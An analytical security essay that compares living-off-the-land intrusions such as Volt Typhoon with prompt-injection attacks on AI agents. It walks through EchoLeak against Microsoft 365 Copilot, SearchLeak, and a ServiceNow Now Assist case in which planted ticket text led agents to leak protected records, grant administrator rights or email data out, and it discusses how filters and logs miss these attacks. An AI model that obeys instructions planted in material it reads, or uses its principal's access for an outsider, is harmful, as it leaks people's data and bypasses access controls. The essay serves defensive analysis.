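# Where the living-off-the-land analogy fails when an AI agent runs the tools

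## What living off the land is, and what its defenders assume

Living off the land means carrying out a computer intrusion with legitimate tools already present and trusted on the victim's systems. The intruder brings little or no malware and instead uses command shells, scripting languages and the utilities that administrators use to manage accounts or copy disks, so each step looks much like ordinary maintenance. The phrase comes from *Living Off the Land*, a 2013 talk at the DerbyCon security conference, in which the researchers Campbell and Graeber promised that familiar Windows tools could log keystrokes, collect hashed passwords and reach other machines "without introducing a single binary". A legitimate program with a history of such misuse is called a LOLBin, short for "living off the land binary". The LOLBAS Project, a public catalogue of these programs, traces the word to a discussion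 on Twitter.

Nobody has a good measure of how common living off the land is, but the available figures are high. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, saw signs of it in 60% of detections as of 2023. ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* cites a figure of 84% of major attacks from Bitdefender, another security company. The gap between the two numbers means little, because one counts detections and the other counts major attacks, and both firms sell products that look for this behaviour.

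Security writers now also use "living off the land" to describe attacks on and by AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as file access, email or a command line. Many organisations already have defences against living off the land, and if the comparison holds, they can use those defences on their agents. Whether that works depends on what the defences assume about intruders and tools. These assumptions are easiest to see in a well-documented human case.

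### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a group of intruders whom Western governments tie to the Chinese state. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and seven other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand issued a joint advisory about the group, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The US agencies had confirmed intrusions at multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam. The group's choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as water treatment or power supply, in a crisis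 or war.

Before entering a target's network, the group learned its layout, its security measures, the names of key IT staff and the habits of its users. It usually gained initial access, the first foothold in a victim's systems, through an internet-facing firewall, router, or gateway for the virtual private network (VPN) that staff use to connect from outside. The group exploited a flaw in the device's software, sometimes one that was not yet publicly known. In one case it probably got in through an unpatched firewall, whose crash logs held evidence of the attack. The group then looked for an administrator's credentials, which in some cases were stored insecurely on the device. With those credentials, it could sign in as an administrator would.

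After that it needed little software of its own. People typed commands by hand, and CISA and its partners list twenty built-in Windows tools and commands that the intruders used just to explore the systems. Some of these report network connections, running programs or signed-in users. Others read event logs or query the directory of accounts. The intruders mainly wanted the directory's database, which holds the name and hashed (scrambled) password of every account on the network. They copied it with Windows' own backup features and probably cracked the passwords elsewhere. Industry investigators described some of the commands as exploratory or experimental, because the intruders kept adjusting and repeating them.

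Volt Typhoon also brought in outside tools. The agencies saw it use a well-known password-stealing program and a disguised program for relaying traffic. It also selectively deleted logs. But the group rarely used malware once inside, and it stayed there mainly by using valid credentials.

The US agencies found signs that the group had had access to some networks for at least five years. For most of such a period, the intruders did almost nothing beyond keeping their access current. In one compromise, for example, they probably copied the account database from three servers over four years, and in another they took it twice in nine months. The agencies suspect that the group sometimes avoided using stolen credentials outside normal working hours so that it wouldn't set off alerts about abnormal account activity.

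### Why it works, and what the agencies advise

The same ten agencies published general guidance alongside the advisory. *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* (CISA, 2024) draws on their responses to intrusions, work with industry, and red-team assessments, which are authorised mock attacks.

Much of their explanation is about trust. Administrators use these programs legitimately, so the files carry valid digital signatures and familiar hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). Vendors of endpoint detection, software that watches individual machines for attacks, may assume the programs are safe. Administrators who fear that this software will block their own work ask for exceptions. The red teams often found LOLBins open to every user on a network, including people who had no need for them.

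Defenders commonly search for intruders using shared indicators of compromise, which are specific traces of known attacks, such as a file hash or a network address. An intruder who brings no files leaves few of these traces and can easily change the rest by renaming a file or rewording a command. CISA's red teams also showed that an attacker could take full control of a network this way with "little to no investment in tooling".

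The agencies attribute much of the difficulty of detection to poor security practices. Many organisations have no record of what normal activity looks like, keep the default logging settings, and have security teams that rarely speak to the IT staff whose work they are supposed to recognise. Even well-run organisations struggle to find a small amount of malicious activity in an enormous volume of logs. CISA reports that its red teams used these techniques often and that defenders rarely noticed, but it gives no detection rate, so its account doesn't show how much good preparation helps. The account is consistent with Volt Typhoon going unnoticed for five years.

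Since the tools are legitimate, the advice is mostly about behaviour. Defenders should log activity in detail and send the logs to a central store that an intruder cannot alter. They should use those logs to build behavioural baselines, or records of what each account, tool or machine normally does, and have automated systems compare current activity against them. They should also reduce false alarms and profile users and machines across several data sources, since a single log entry rarely shows whether activity is malicious.

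The rest of the advice limits what an intruder can do. CISA and its partners recommend allowlisting, under which only approved programs run, and dividing the network into segments so that one stolen account does not give access to everything. Administrators should use a small set of tools from dedicated workstations, sign in with a second factor that resists phishing, and hold elevated rights only for as long as a task needs them. Servers that don't need internet access should not have it. If defenders find an intruder, they should identify the most powerful account the intruder controlled and reset credentials accordingly. The agencies also ask software makers to ship safer defaults and provide good logs at no extra charge. They acknowledge that there is no foolproof way to prevent or detect the technique.

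### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model only produces text. To act, it produces a request, known as a tool call, in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a mailbox search and the words to search for. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model processes before producing the next request. A sequence of tool calls in which each step uses the result of the one before is a tool chain.

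Conventional automation also strings steps together, but a programmer has fixed the order beforehand. In many agents, the model chooses the order as it goes. *Agentic AI* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, describes designs ranging from workflows written into the code to systems where every decision depends on the conversation and the model's reasoning. The closer a system is to the second kind, the more the model is the operator, meaning whoever or whatever chooses and runs the next step. The principal is the person or organisation the agent should act for.

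Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find last month's unpaid invoices and email a summary to the finance team. The assistant searches the mailbox, opens the attachments, checks the amounts against the accounts system and sends the email. But one invoice, from a supplier the employee has never met, contains a sentence telling the assistant to copy the summary to an outside address. The model receives both the employee's request and the supplier's sentence as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks only the employee's request as an order.

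Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, as in a chat window, and indirect when the text is in material the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or the output of another tool. OWASP traces the weakness to the lack of separation between data and instructions in AI agents. Sotiropoulos (2026) writes in *Agentic Security* that agents "interpret text as intent". Indirect injection matters most for the comparison with living off the land, because the attacker needs no account on the victim's systems. The agent already has one, and it becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

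### How the phrase reached agents

The vocabulary spread quickly and loosely. SecurityWeek's *Living off the AI* describes a progression in which intruders first used the tools on a machine, then hid behind popular cloud services ("living off the cloud"), and are now turning to assistants, agents and the connections between them. An early example came from the security company Cato Networks, whose researchers examined how Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, connected AI agents to support tickets. According to PointGuard AI's account of the work, an attacker could put instructions in a ticket and have the agent carry out unintended actions entirely through legitimate interfaces. PointGuard AI, also a security vendor, explicitly compared this to living off the land.

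Other writers use nearly the same phrase for something else. Oesch, Hutchins and two co-authors at Oak Ridge National Laboratory coined "living off the LLM" for malware that finds a language model on the victim's computer and has it write the code the attack needs. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) extends the idea to models that vendors build into web browsers, which users may not know are there. In both cases, the intruder is already on the machine and uses the model as a sort of LOLBin that writes programs.

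"Living off the agent" usually means that an attacker redirects an agent that has its own tools and permissions. Aviatrix's *Living off the Agent* ties the phrase to a category that OWASP calls tool misuse. OWASP's volunteers began publishing on threats to agents in February 2025, and in December they released a list of the ten most important risks, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Tool misuse ranks second, behind the hijacking of an agent's goals. OWASP's longer taxonomy defines it as manipulating an agent into abusing tools it may legitimately use, "while staying within granted permissions". According to the taxonomy, detection is difficult because the agent can chain tools into complex sequences of seemingly legitimate actions.

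That definition would pass for a description of Volt Typhoon if "agent" were replaced with "administrator's account". In both cases the tools are the organisation's own and would pass any malware scan, and the permissions are valid. Zeki Turedi, a field chief technology officer at CrowdStrike, told ITPro that organisations give agents "the full privilege of the human user" and that an agent can reach further across a company than PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, could. An agent's reach depends on how much the company chooses to connect to it, and Turedi's employer sells monitoring. Any organisation can check its own configuration to see whether its agents have a user's full privileges.

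The likeness also holds for single steps, each of which can look legitimate by itself. In one of OWASP's hypothetical scenarios, an attacker gets a customer service agent to look up valuable customer records and then send them out through an automated email system. Both actions are part of the agent's job, and only the combination is wrong. Sotiropoulos makes the same point in the slides, where the harmful sequence stays "in policy". Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists unsafe chaining of legitimate tools among the causes of misuse. A defender who checks each action separately will miss the attack, as would one who checked Volt Typhoon's commands that way.

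Even identifying which actions an agent took can be hard. ITPro cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 68% of respondents said they could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity.

OWASP's categories are less precise about how an agent comes to do harm. In 2025 an attacker planted a destructive instruction in the published code of Amazon's Q coding assistant. Amazon unknowingly shipped it to users, but the instruction failed to run as intended. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the incident as their example of tool misuse, while the taxonomy that OWASP updated alongside the list puts it under supply chain attacks. Both labels are defensible, because the first describes what the agent would have done and the second describes how the instruction reached it. But the two problems need different defences, and "living off the agent" covers only the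 first, so the phrase may describe the tools well but reveal very little about their operator.

### Six assumptions

The six premises below are an interpretation of the 2024 guidance, because CISA and its partners never list their premises there. The agencies state some of them explicitly, and the others follow from what they tell defenders to look for. All six were reasonable at the time, since the guidance addresses human intruders and conventional programs.

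1. Entry leaves a trace at a login or a host. The guidance implies this through the places it sends defenders to look. In authentication logs they should watch for sign-ins at odd hours, for many attempts followed by a success, and for one account active in two distant places. On hosts, meaning individual computers, they should notice when an office program starts a scripting tool. The nearest thing to a statement is a remark about evidence: defenders can find traces on a host without special preparation unless the intruder deletes them, whereas traces in network traffic are lost if no sensor captured them. Volt Typhoon fits well enough, with its crash logs and VPN sessions. Even so, the premise concerns an attacker who has to get in. It has less to offer against one whose message an agent fetches in the normal course of its work.

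2. A session belongs to someone whose purpose can be judged. Half of this is explicit. In a worked example the agencies say that recorded command lines give essential information about the "nature and intent" of a process, and they want defenders to ask who ran a command and whether it suits that account's usual work. The other half, that a single responsible party stands behind the session, they leave unsaid. Their advice on profiling users names two things it should uncover, insider threats and compromised accounts. So either the rightful owner has turned or somebody else has taken the account. An agent that runs under its proper account, on its proper machine, and follows a stranger's sentence is neither.

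3. Privileged and automated accounts behave regularly enough to baseline. This one the guidance states outright. Defenders should establish which tools administrators use, which commands they run, when they are active, which devices they touch and in what order. For automated accounts the agencies are stricter: their use should be "predictably bounded" by time of day, by the machines at either end, and by the accounts they can affect. The wording is a demand on the organisation, and the agencies know that many fall short, since they complain elsewhere that management software and vulnerability scanners drown analysts in suspicious-looking events. Volt Typhoon had already exposed a limit from the other side. An intruder who studies the baseline first can stay within it.

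4. A tool given the same input does the same thing. The guidance only implies this, probably because nobody would have thought to write it down. Its advice on LOLBins supposes that a program may always appear with a particular command line or a particular user, so that anything else deserves an alert. Its worked examples go further and match a known command to the files, log entries and network connections it will produce. The agencies do warn that intruders abbreviate or rephrase commands to slip past a search. That makes for more spellings, but the effect of each stays fixed, and a patient defender can list them. They come closest to an exception when they address software makers. There they ask for limits on dynamic code execution, the ability of a product to generate and run new code as it goes, because it makes products versatile but leaves traces that are hard to detect. An agent with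 a command line is versatile in just that way.

5. There is time to hunt between entry and harm. This too is implied. Threat hunting means that analysts search through stored records for an intruder whom no alarm has caught, and it pays off only if the intruder has yet to finish. The agencies recommend longer log storage so that hunters can find intruders over "immediate and extended dwell periods". They report that investigations in large organisations may take several months, and they treat this as a serious problem, since the intruder expands access in the meantime, though not as one that makes investigating pointless. They even allow for defenders who would rather not alert an intruder, for intelligence reasons, and who quietly reduce the account's privileges instead. Against a group that waits for years this is sensible. The guidance also asks for continual automated review of logs,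 so it does not rest everything on patience, but it sets no figure for how fast a defender must be.

6. The tool takes no part in the decision. The guidance implies this most thoroughly of all, because its whole treatment of LOLBins depends on it. The programs are safe in an administrator's hands and dangerous in an intruder's, so defenders should decide who may use which tool for what, enforce that as policy, and raise an alert when someone departs from it. All the judgement sits with people. The agencies' longer-term advice loosens this slightly: under a zero-trust design, in which no program or account is trusted automatically, an organisation would examine how binaries are used and confirm that they behave as they should. Still, the object under examination is a program that does what its user tells it. An agent picks the tool, fills in the details and sometimes declines, as Oesch and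 colleagues found when a model in their preliminary tests turned down a plainly malicious request.

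## EchoLeak: an email in place of a stolen password

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mail, files and chats the employee is allowed to open and answers from what it finds. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security worked out how an outsider could steal some of that material by sending the employee an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities.

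Aim told Microsoft about the flaw that month. According to Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then found further problems around the flaw in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), dates the full repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was "on the (very) high side". By this account, the delay was partly because the problem was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

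Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored it 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, lists both scores and the ratings behind them. Both organizations agree that the attack is simple and requires no privileges or action by the user. They disagree on whether an attacker could also tamper with data and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

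Nobody seems to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft's disclosure said that no one had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and CISA's entry in the public record, dated three days after publication, also lists no exploitation. Microsoft runs the service, so it is best placed to know, but it also has the most to lose from reporting an attack. Aim had less reason to play the matter down, and it knew of no affected customers either. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration against a real product, and what follows describes how it would have looked as an intrusion.

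### What happened, in outline

An outside attacker sends an employee a text-only email. Later the employee asks Copilot about a subject the email appears to cover. Copilot retrieves the email along with the employee's own material, follows the email's instructions, picks out sensitive information, and produces an answer that sends some of it to a server the attacker controls. Microsoft had a filter that screened incoming text for prompt injection and others that restricted what an answer could contain or connect to, but they failed in turn. Copilot could also leave the email out of the sources it named, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

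Aim called this a "zero-click" attack, which is accurate but easy to misread. Goldman describes Copilot scanning the user's mail in the background. In the technical accounts, nothing happens until the employee asks a related question, as the victim does in the demonstration video that SC Media describes. An attacker could make Copilot more likely to retrieve the email but could not choose when it would do so.

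Anything in Copilot's context when it answered was at risk. Aim's own write-up, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), lists the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, stored files or Teams conversations, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

Aim's publications differ slightly on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security blames the default configuration in *EchoLeak*, a short question-and-answer page, and mentions that organisations can stop Copilot from using external emails. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft introduced such options with its patches, which may explain the discrepancy.

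Aim also describes Copilot as an agent, which is a loose use of the term here, since Copilot only retrieved some text and wrote one answer. Reddy and Gujral point out that it could not send an email by itself. EchoLeak is therefore a poor example of a long tool chain, but it is useful for studying entry because the attacker got in even though Copilot could do so little.

### The same theft with a password

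The obvious comparison is an intruder who steals the employee's password and signs in to read the same mailbox. EchoLeak never became an incident, so there are no victim's logs to examine, but the attack's design is clear enough to infer what the usual records would have shown.

| Record | Intruder with a stolen password | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | A sign-in that the employee did not make, perhaps at an odd hour or after failed attempts | The employee's own sign-in |
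| Multi-factor authentication | A failed second factor, a prompt the employee did not expect, or a newly registered device | The employee's own second factor, accepted as usual |
| Location check | A session from an unfamiliar address, possibly while the employee is active somewhere else | The employee's usual address |
| Endpoint logs | Unfamiliar programs or commands if the intruder reaches a company machine; nothing if the intruder only reads webmail | A browser or office program displaying an answer from Copilot |

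Real intrusions are less tidy than the password column suggests. Volt Typhoon may at times have kept to office hours. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm, describes a group that telephones help desks, poses as an employee, and asks for a password reset and new multi-factor settings. Other intruders, including several in 2026, steal the token that a browser holds after a successful login, so they never face the second factor. But in each of these cases someone other than the employee is using a session in the employee's name. A defender might miss that session but can look for it. Mandiant's definition of a stolen-credential case depends on such a session, because the first evidence of malicious activity is typically the attacker logging on.

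In EchoLeak, the attacker never logs on. Only employees could use Copilot, as Ravia stresses, and that restriction held throughout. An employee asked the question, using the right account on the right machine. The first of the six assumptions, that entry leaves a trace at a login or a host, fails because the attacker doesn't take over an account. An organisation could follow CISA's advice on authentication logs exactly and still miss the attack, because the sign-ins were legitimate.

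Some evidence would have survived elsewhere. The email would still be in the mailbox unless somebody deleted it, and a stored copy of what Copilot read and wrote would show the instructions arriving and the data leaving. But a mail system records thousands of messages from outsiders every day, so an investigator would have to suspect Copilot first and then work back to the email.

The attacker also gets less from EchoLeak than from a stolen password. They can read only a little data at a time, and each new attempt needs another email and another question from the employee. They cannot explore a session, change settings or add accounts. Microsoft fixed the flaw for every customer at once, whereas organisations have to find and reset stolen passwords account by account. But customers had already been exposed for months, with no way of knowing about the flaw.

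### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem is much older than language models. The standard account is Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and Tymshare's staff let it write to the system directory where it was installed so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one customer named that file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

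Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. In Hardy's analysis, the problem was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer and Tymshare, and could not mark which one applied to a given file.

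Simple repairs didn't work. Blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files open, and blocking the whole directory would have shut out people with good reason to write there. Tymshare then added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file couldn't have the compiler write its output there.

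Copilot fits the description well. It had an employee's right to read internal material and used that right for someone who lacked it. But the compiler's only error was to apply the wrong party's permission. The customer had started it legitimately and supplied a file name where one belonged. In EchoLeak, the outsider had not started anything, and the email was supposed to be material for Copilot to consult. Copilot first treated the email as an instruction, then applied the wrong party's permission in following it.

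That extra confusion limits how far Hardy's remedy applies to AI agents. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from a security vendor, recommends capabilities for these agents. They would help when a task needs few of them, since an assistant that only summarises a stranger's email doesn't need the salary files. But an employee who asks what the company knows about a project needs Copilot to search both the mailbox and the files. Copilot would then hold proper capabilities for both, and the stranger's email could still influence how it used them.

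### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't transfer

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) discussed the confused deputy in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article was written for security professionals who thought they had seen this problem before. The NCSC identifies its author, the technical director for platforms research, only as David C because it belongs to an intelligence agency and withholds most surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

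Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website builds a query by joining its own command to text a visitor typed into a form, a malicious visitor can type text that the database executes as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as a value whatever it contains, so the defence doesn't need to recognise an attack.

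A language model has no such second channel. It receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so they should limit how often it goes wrong and how much harm results. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

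In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog post on Aim's findings, the programmer Willison (2025) had made the comparison that David C calls dangerous. He wrote that everything reaches the model joined together, as in a classic SQL injection. The two disagree less than it seems, because Willison is describing the cause, which is similar, and David C is warning readers not to expect the same fix. Willison also doubted that EchoLeak was new, having seen the pattern in a dozen products, each of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and some way of sending data out.

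The NCSC's argument has to be weighed against attempts to separate instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction, or mark outside text so the model can tell where it begins and ends. David C accepts that marking helps and cites work in which Microsoft found that it made injection harder. Reddy and Gujral go further and argue that strictly separating trusted from untrusted content could have blocked EchoLeak.

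One of the two ideas in their proposal is to tag the outsider's email and tell the model not to obey anything inside the tags. But the tags and the instruction are just more tokens for the model to process. A well-trained model may respect them nearly always, but nothing enforces this, and an attacker can try again by sending another email. A tagging scheme that defeated 99 attempts in 100 would be excellent as a spam filter but inadequate for protecting the company's files. A parameterised query has no such failure rate for an attacker to exploit.

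Their other idea is never to put outside emails into the same prompt as internal documents. Ordinary software can enforce that before the model sees anything, so it would have stopped EchoLeak whatever the email said. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that this would make Copilot less useful, because it might then ignore relevant information. David C recommends a similar rule, taken from a social media exchange in which Willison took part: when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to the employee's files as soon as it opened the stranger's email. The Record notes that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Researchers have since designed architectures that limit what an agent can do after a prompt injection while giving up less of its usefulness.

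Filters that try to recognise injections are the weakest answer to David C, since Microsoft had one and it failed. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and blames a shortage of good training examples. Aim's optimism about detection deserves some scepticism because the company sells guardrails for this purpose. Its account of why Microsoft's filter missed the email is better evidence, because its researchers had a working attack.

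So the NCSC's claim holds in a fairly narrow form. No one has given a model the equivalent of a parameterised query, and training and tagging only make the model less likely to follow the wrong text. But the claim concerns current models, and David C bases it on how they work and doesn't prove it for all possible models. Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw was mixing trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process", but he still thought researchers might teach models to tell the two apart. For now, the firm boundaries have to be in the software around the model.

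### Does injection replace credential theft?

Figures published in 2026 show attackers moving away from stolen credentials as a way in, but mostly towards unpatched software and phone calls rather than emails like EchoLeak's.

Verizon, the telecoms company, publishes a large annual study of breaches, and its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), exploitation of software vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as the most common route of initial access for the first time in the study's 19-year history. Security Point Break (2026) puts exploitation at 31%, up from 20% a year earlier, and credential abuse at 13%. Credential abuse fell partly because Verizon moved pretexting, the use of an invented story to win someone's trust, into its own category. Attackers also abuse credentials after entry, and CIS's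 *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches.

Mandiant's figures from its own 2025 investigations support the same conclusion. Where it could identify how the intruder got in, exploits accounted for 32% of cases, voice phishing for 11%, access passed on from an earlier intruder for 10%, and stolen credentials for 9%, down from 16% in 2024. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6%. The 9% understates the role of passwords, because a caller who talks an employee into giving one up counts under voice phishing. But for cloud services, which are the closer comparison for Copilot, SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's shares as 23% for voice phishing, 16% for stolen credentials and only 6% for exploits.

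Mandiant does not list prompt injection among the ways attackers get in. Its list of minor routes includes SQL injection, even though David C describes that flaw as rare in websites now. Kutscher (2026), summarizing the report for Mandiant in *M-Trends 2026*, mentions prompt injection only as something Mandiant's red teams use, and states that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches "were the direct result of AI".

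This absence doesn't show that the risk is zero. Mandiant can only classify cases that somebody noticed and whose beginning it could reconstruct, and an attack like EchoLeak leaves an investigator very little to start from. Mandiant also counts any entry through a vulnerability with a CVE identifier as an exploit. EchoLeak has such an identifier, so a theft by this route would probably have gone into that category, the largest, without being labeled as injection. Companies were also still early in adopting agents in 2025. Gruss told Goldman that June that most were still only experimenting with them.

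Still, the vulnerabilities that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often were in business servers from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and it would be surprising if many injections were hidden among those cases. More likely, injection was a rare way in through the end of 2025 and attackers had easier ones. The figures stop there, so they don't show what happened in 2026.

Researchers kept finding flaws of this kind. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes one in the search function of Copilot's enterprise version, which the security company disclosed in June 2026. This one required the employee to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then searched the employee's data on the attacker's instructions, and some of what it found went to the attacker. Varonis writes that the attacker in effect inherits the victim's access "without ever authenticating". The Next Web's *A single click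 on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its severity score was only 6.5 because the attack needed a click, and that Microsoft had fixed it and found no evidence of malicious use. Varonis had earlier shown a similar attack, Reprompt, on the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched that flaw in January 2026.

SearchLeak is a problem for proposals that rely on tagging outside text. In EchoLeak, the attacker's words arrived in an email, which software could have labelled as coming from a stranger. In SearchLeak, the link put the attacker's words where the employee's own question belongs, so even a system that separated the user's request from everything else would have treated them as trusted.

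It also complicates the idea that injection can substitute for credential theft, because mailboxes contain credentials. Varonis lists one-time security codes and password-reset links among what an attacker could have taken, and warns that they could lead to account takeover. An intruder who used them would have to sign in somewhere, and the login system could then record the sign-in.

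## ServiceNow's Now Assist: whose action does the log record?

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Much of the work is handling tickets, which employees open to report problems and staff sort and update until they have solved them. Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, includes agents that do some of this work. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, which sells protection for cloud software, showed how text planted in one ticket could make these agents disclose the contents of another.

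For the test, Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. This user opened a ticket with instructions in its description. An administrator then had an agent process the ticket. The agent's job was to read and categorise tickets, so it couldn't carry out the instructions alone, and it enlisted a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a protected ticket into the first user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

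Costello calls this second-order prompt injection. It is indirect injection in which the agent that reads the text hands the work to a more capable one. By default, ServiceNow grouped agents that a customer had published to the same place and let them find and call each other, often without the customer realising. The possible damage depended on the group's tools. In other tests, an agent gave a user administrator rights or emailed the contents of records out of the organisation. All these attacks needed tools that ran without a person's approval.

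### A flaw or a feature

ServiceNow's security team confirmed to Costello that the agents were working as designed, and the company changed its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello did not dispute that the behaviour was intended. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes him as calling the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default options.

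The company took a different view of another problem that AppOmni found in October 2025, which could have let someone with no account impersonate a legitimate user. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that this flaw received a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3, and that on 30 October ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts. The two decisions are consistent, because the impersonation flaw let a person act under a false identity, while in Costello's test everyone kept their own identity and the agents used only rights that the administrator had. Even so, a user in that test obtained text that the access rules were meant to withhold.

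The label mattered because a company doesn't patch intended behaviour. Microsoft could repair EchoLeak for all its customers at once, whereas each ServiceNow customer had to review its own configuration. Soon afterwards, in December 2025, ServiceNow did add a relevant control called role masking, which limits an agent to some of the rights of the person who starts it. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes the feature without linking it to Costello's work, and it may already have been in development. As of September 2026, agents still run by default under the identity of whoever starts them, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*.

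There is no known victim. The AI Agent Index, a public survey of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the finding under risk research and notes that it is not an incident report. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, so it has an incentive to exaggerate the urgency, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour behind the result.

### One change, followed through the records

Suppose an investigator later finds the contents of a protected ticket in another person's ticket. The investigator has to answer five questions, and each answer is in a different place.

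| Question | Answer in Costello's test | Where an investigator might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the instruction? | The user with few rights | The history of the ticket that user opened |
| Who started the session? | The administrator | Login records and the agents' run log |
| Which agent changed the record? | The record-management agent, at the categorising agent's request | The agents' run log |
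| Whose permissions applied? | The administrator's | The agents' configuration |
| Whose name is on the change? | Probably the administrator's, or just "AI" | The activity log of the changed record |

The last answer is the least certain, because Costello doesn't report it and ServiceNow's products seem to vary. In a post on the company's forum, *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it* (2026), a customer complained that updates made through an older chat feature carried the administrator's name, while those made through its replacement, an agent, carried only the label "AI". Someone replied that this was correct, since the agent had made the update. Both labels are defensible, but neither identifies the person who wrote the ticket.

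Other posts suggest that customers can struggle to identify the agent. In *How to find AI agent updated history*, a customer named divyanshupa had built an agent workflow that changes employees' medical policies. The record's history showed an identifier that differed on every run and that the customer could not trace. In *Execution Plan for AI Agent is not included the related record*, another customer found that the run log left out the affected record when a person started the agent, but included it when an automatic trigger did. These are reports from single customers, and a configuration mistake may explain them, but a person also started the agent in Costello's test.

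An investigator would also need an earlier version of the ticket to find the instruction, because the stolen text replaced the original description that contained it.

An investigator who has all five answers can solve the case, but getting from the last to the first is difficult. The name on the change points to the agent or the administrator, and neither gives the investigator an obvious reason to ask who wrote a ticket that the administrator only wanted sorted.

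### Reading purpose from a session

Analysts infer a human intruder's purpose from what the intruder does. With Volt Typhoon, they used the choice of targets and the repeated, adjusted commands as evidence. A mistyped command, a long hesitation or a regular working day can also be informative. An intruder can fake some of this, and none of it proves a purpose, but it all comes from the person whose purpose the analysts are trying to judge.

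In Costello's test, the administrator's conduct is fully visible and entirely innocent. The agents' conduct shows few of the usual signs of motive, since an agent has no working hours and a pause may only mean that a server was busy. The choice of target still reveals something, because somebody wanted that particular ticket. But that person did nothing in the session, and their only recorded act was to open a ticket, which is routine at a help desk. An analyst may also have the model's written reasoning, though how well that reveals a motive is a separate question.

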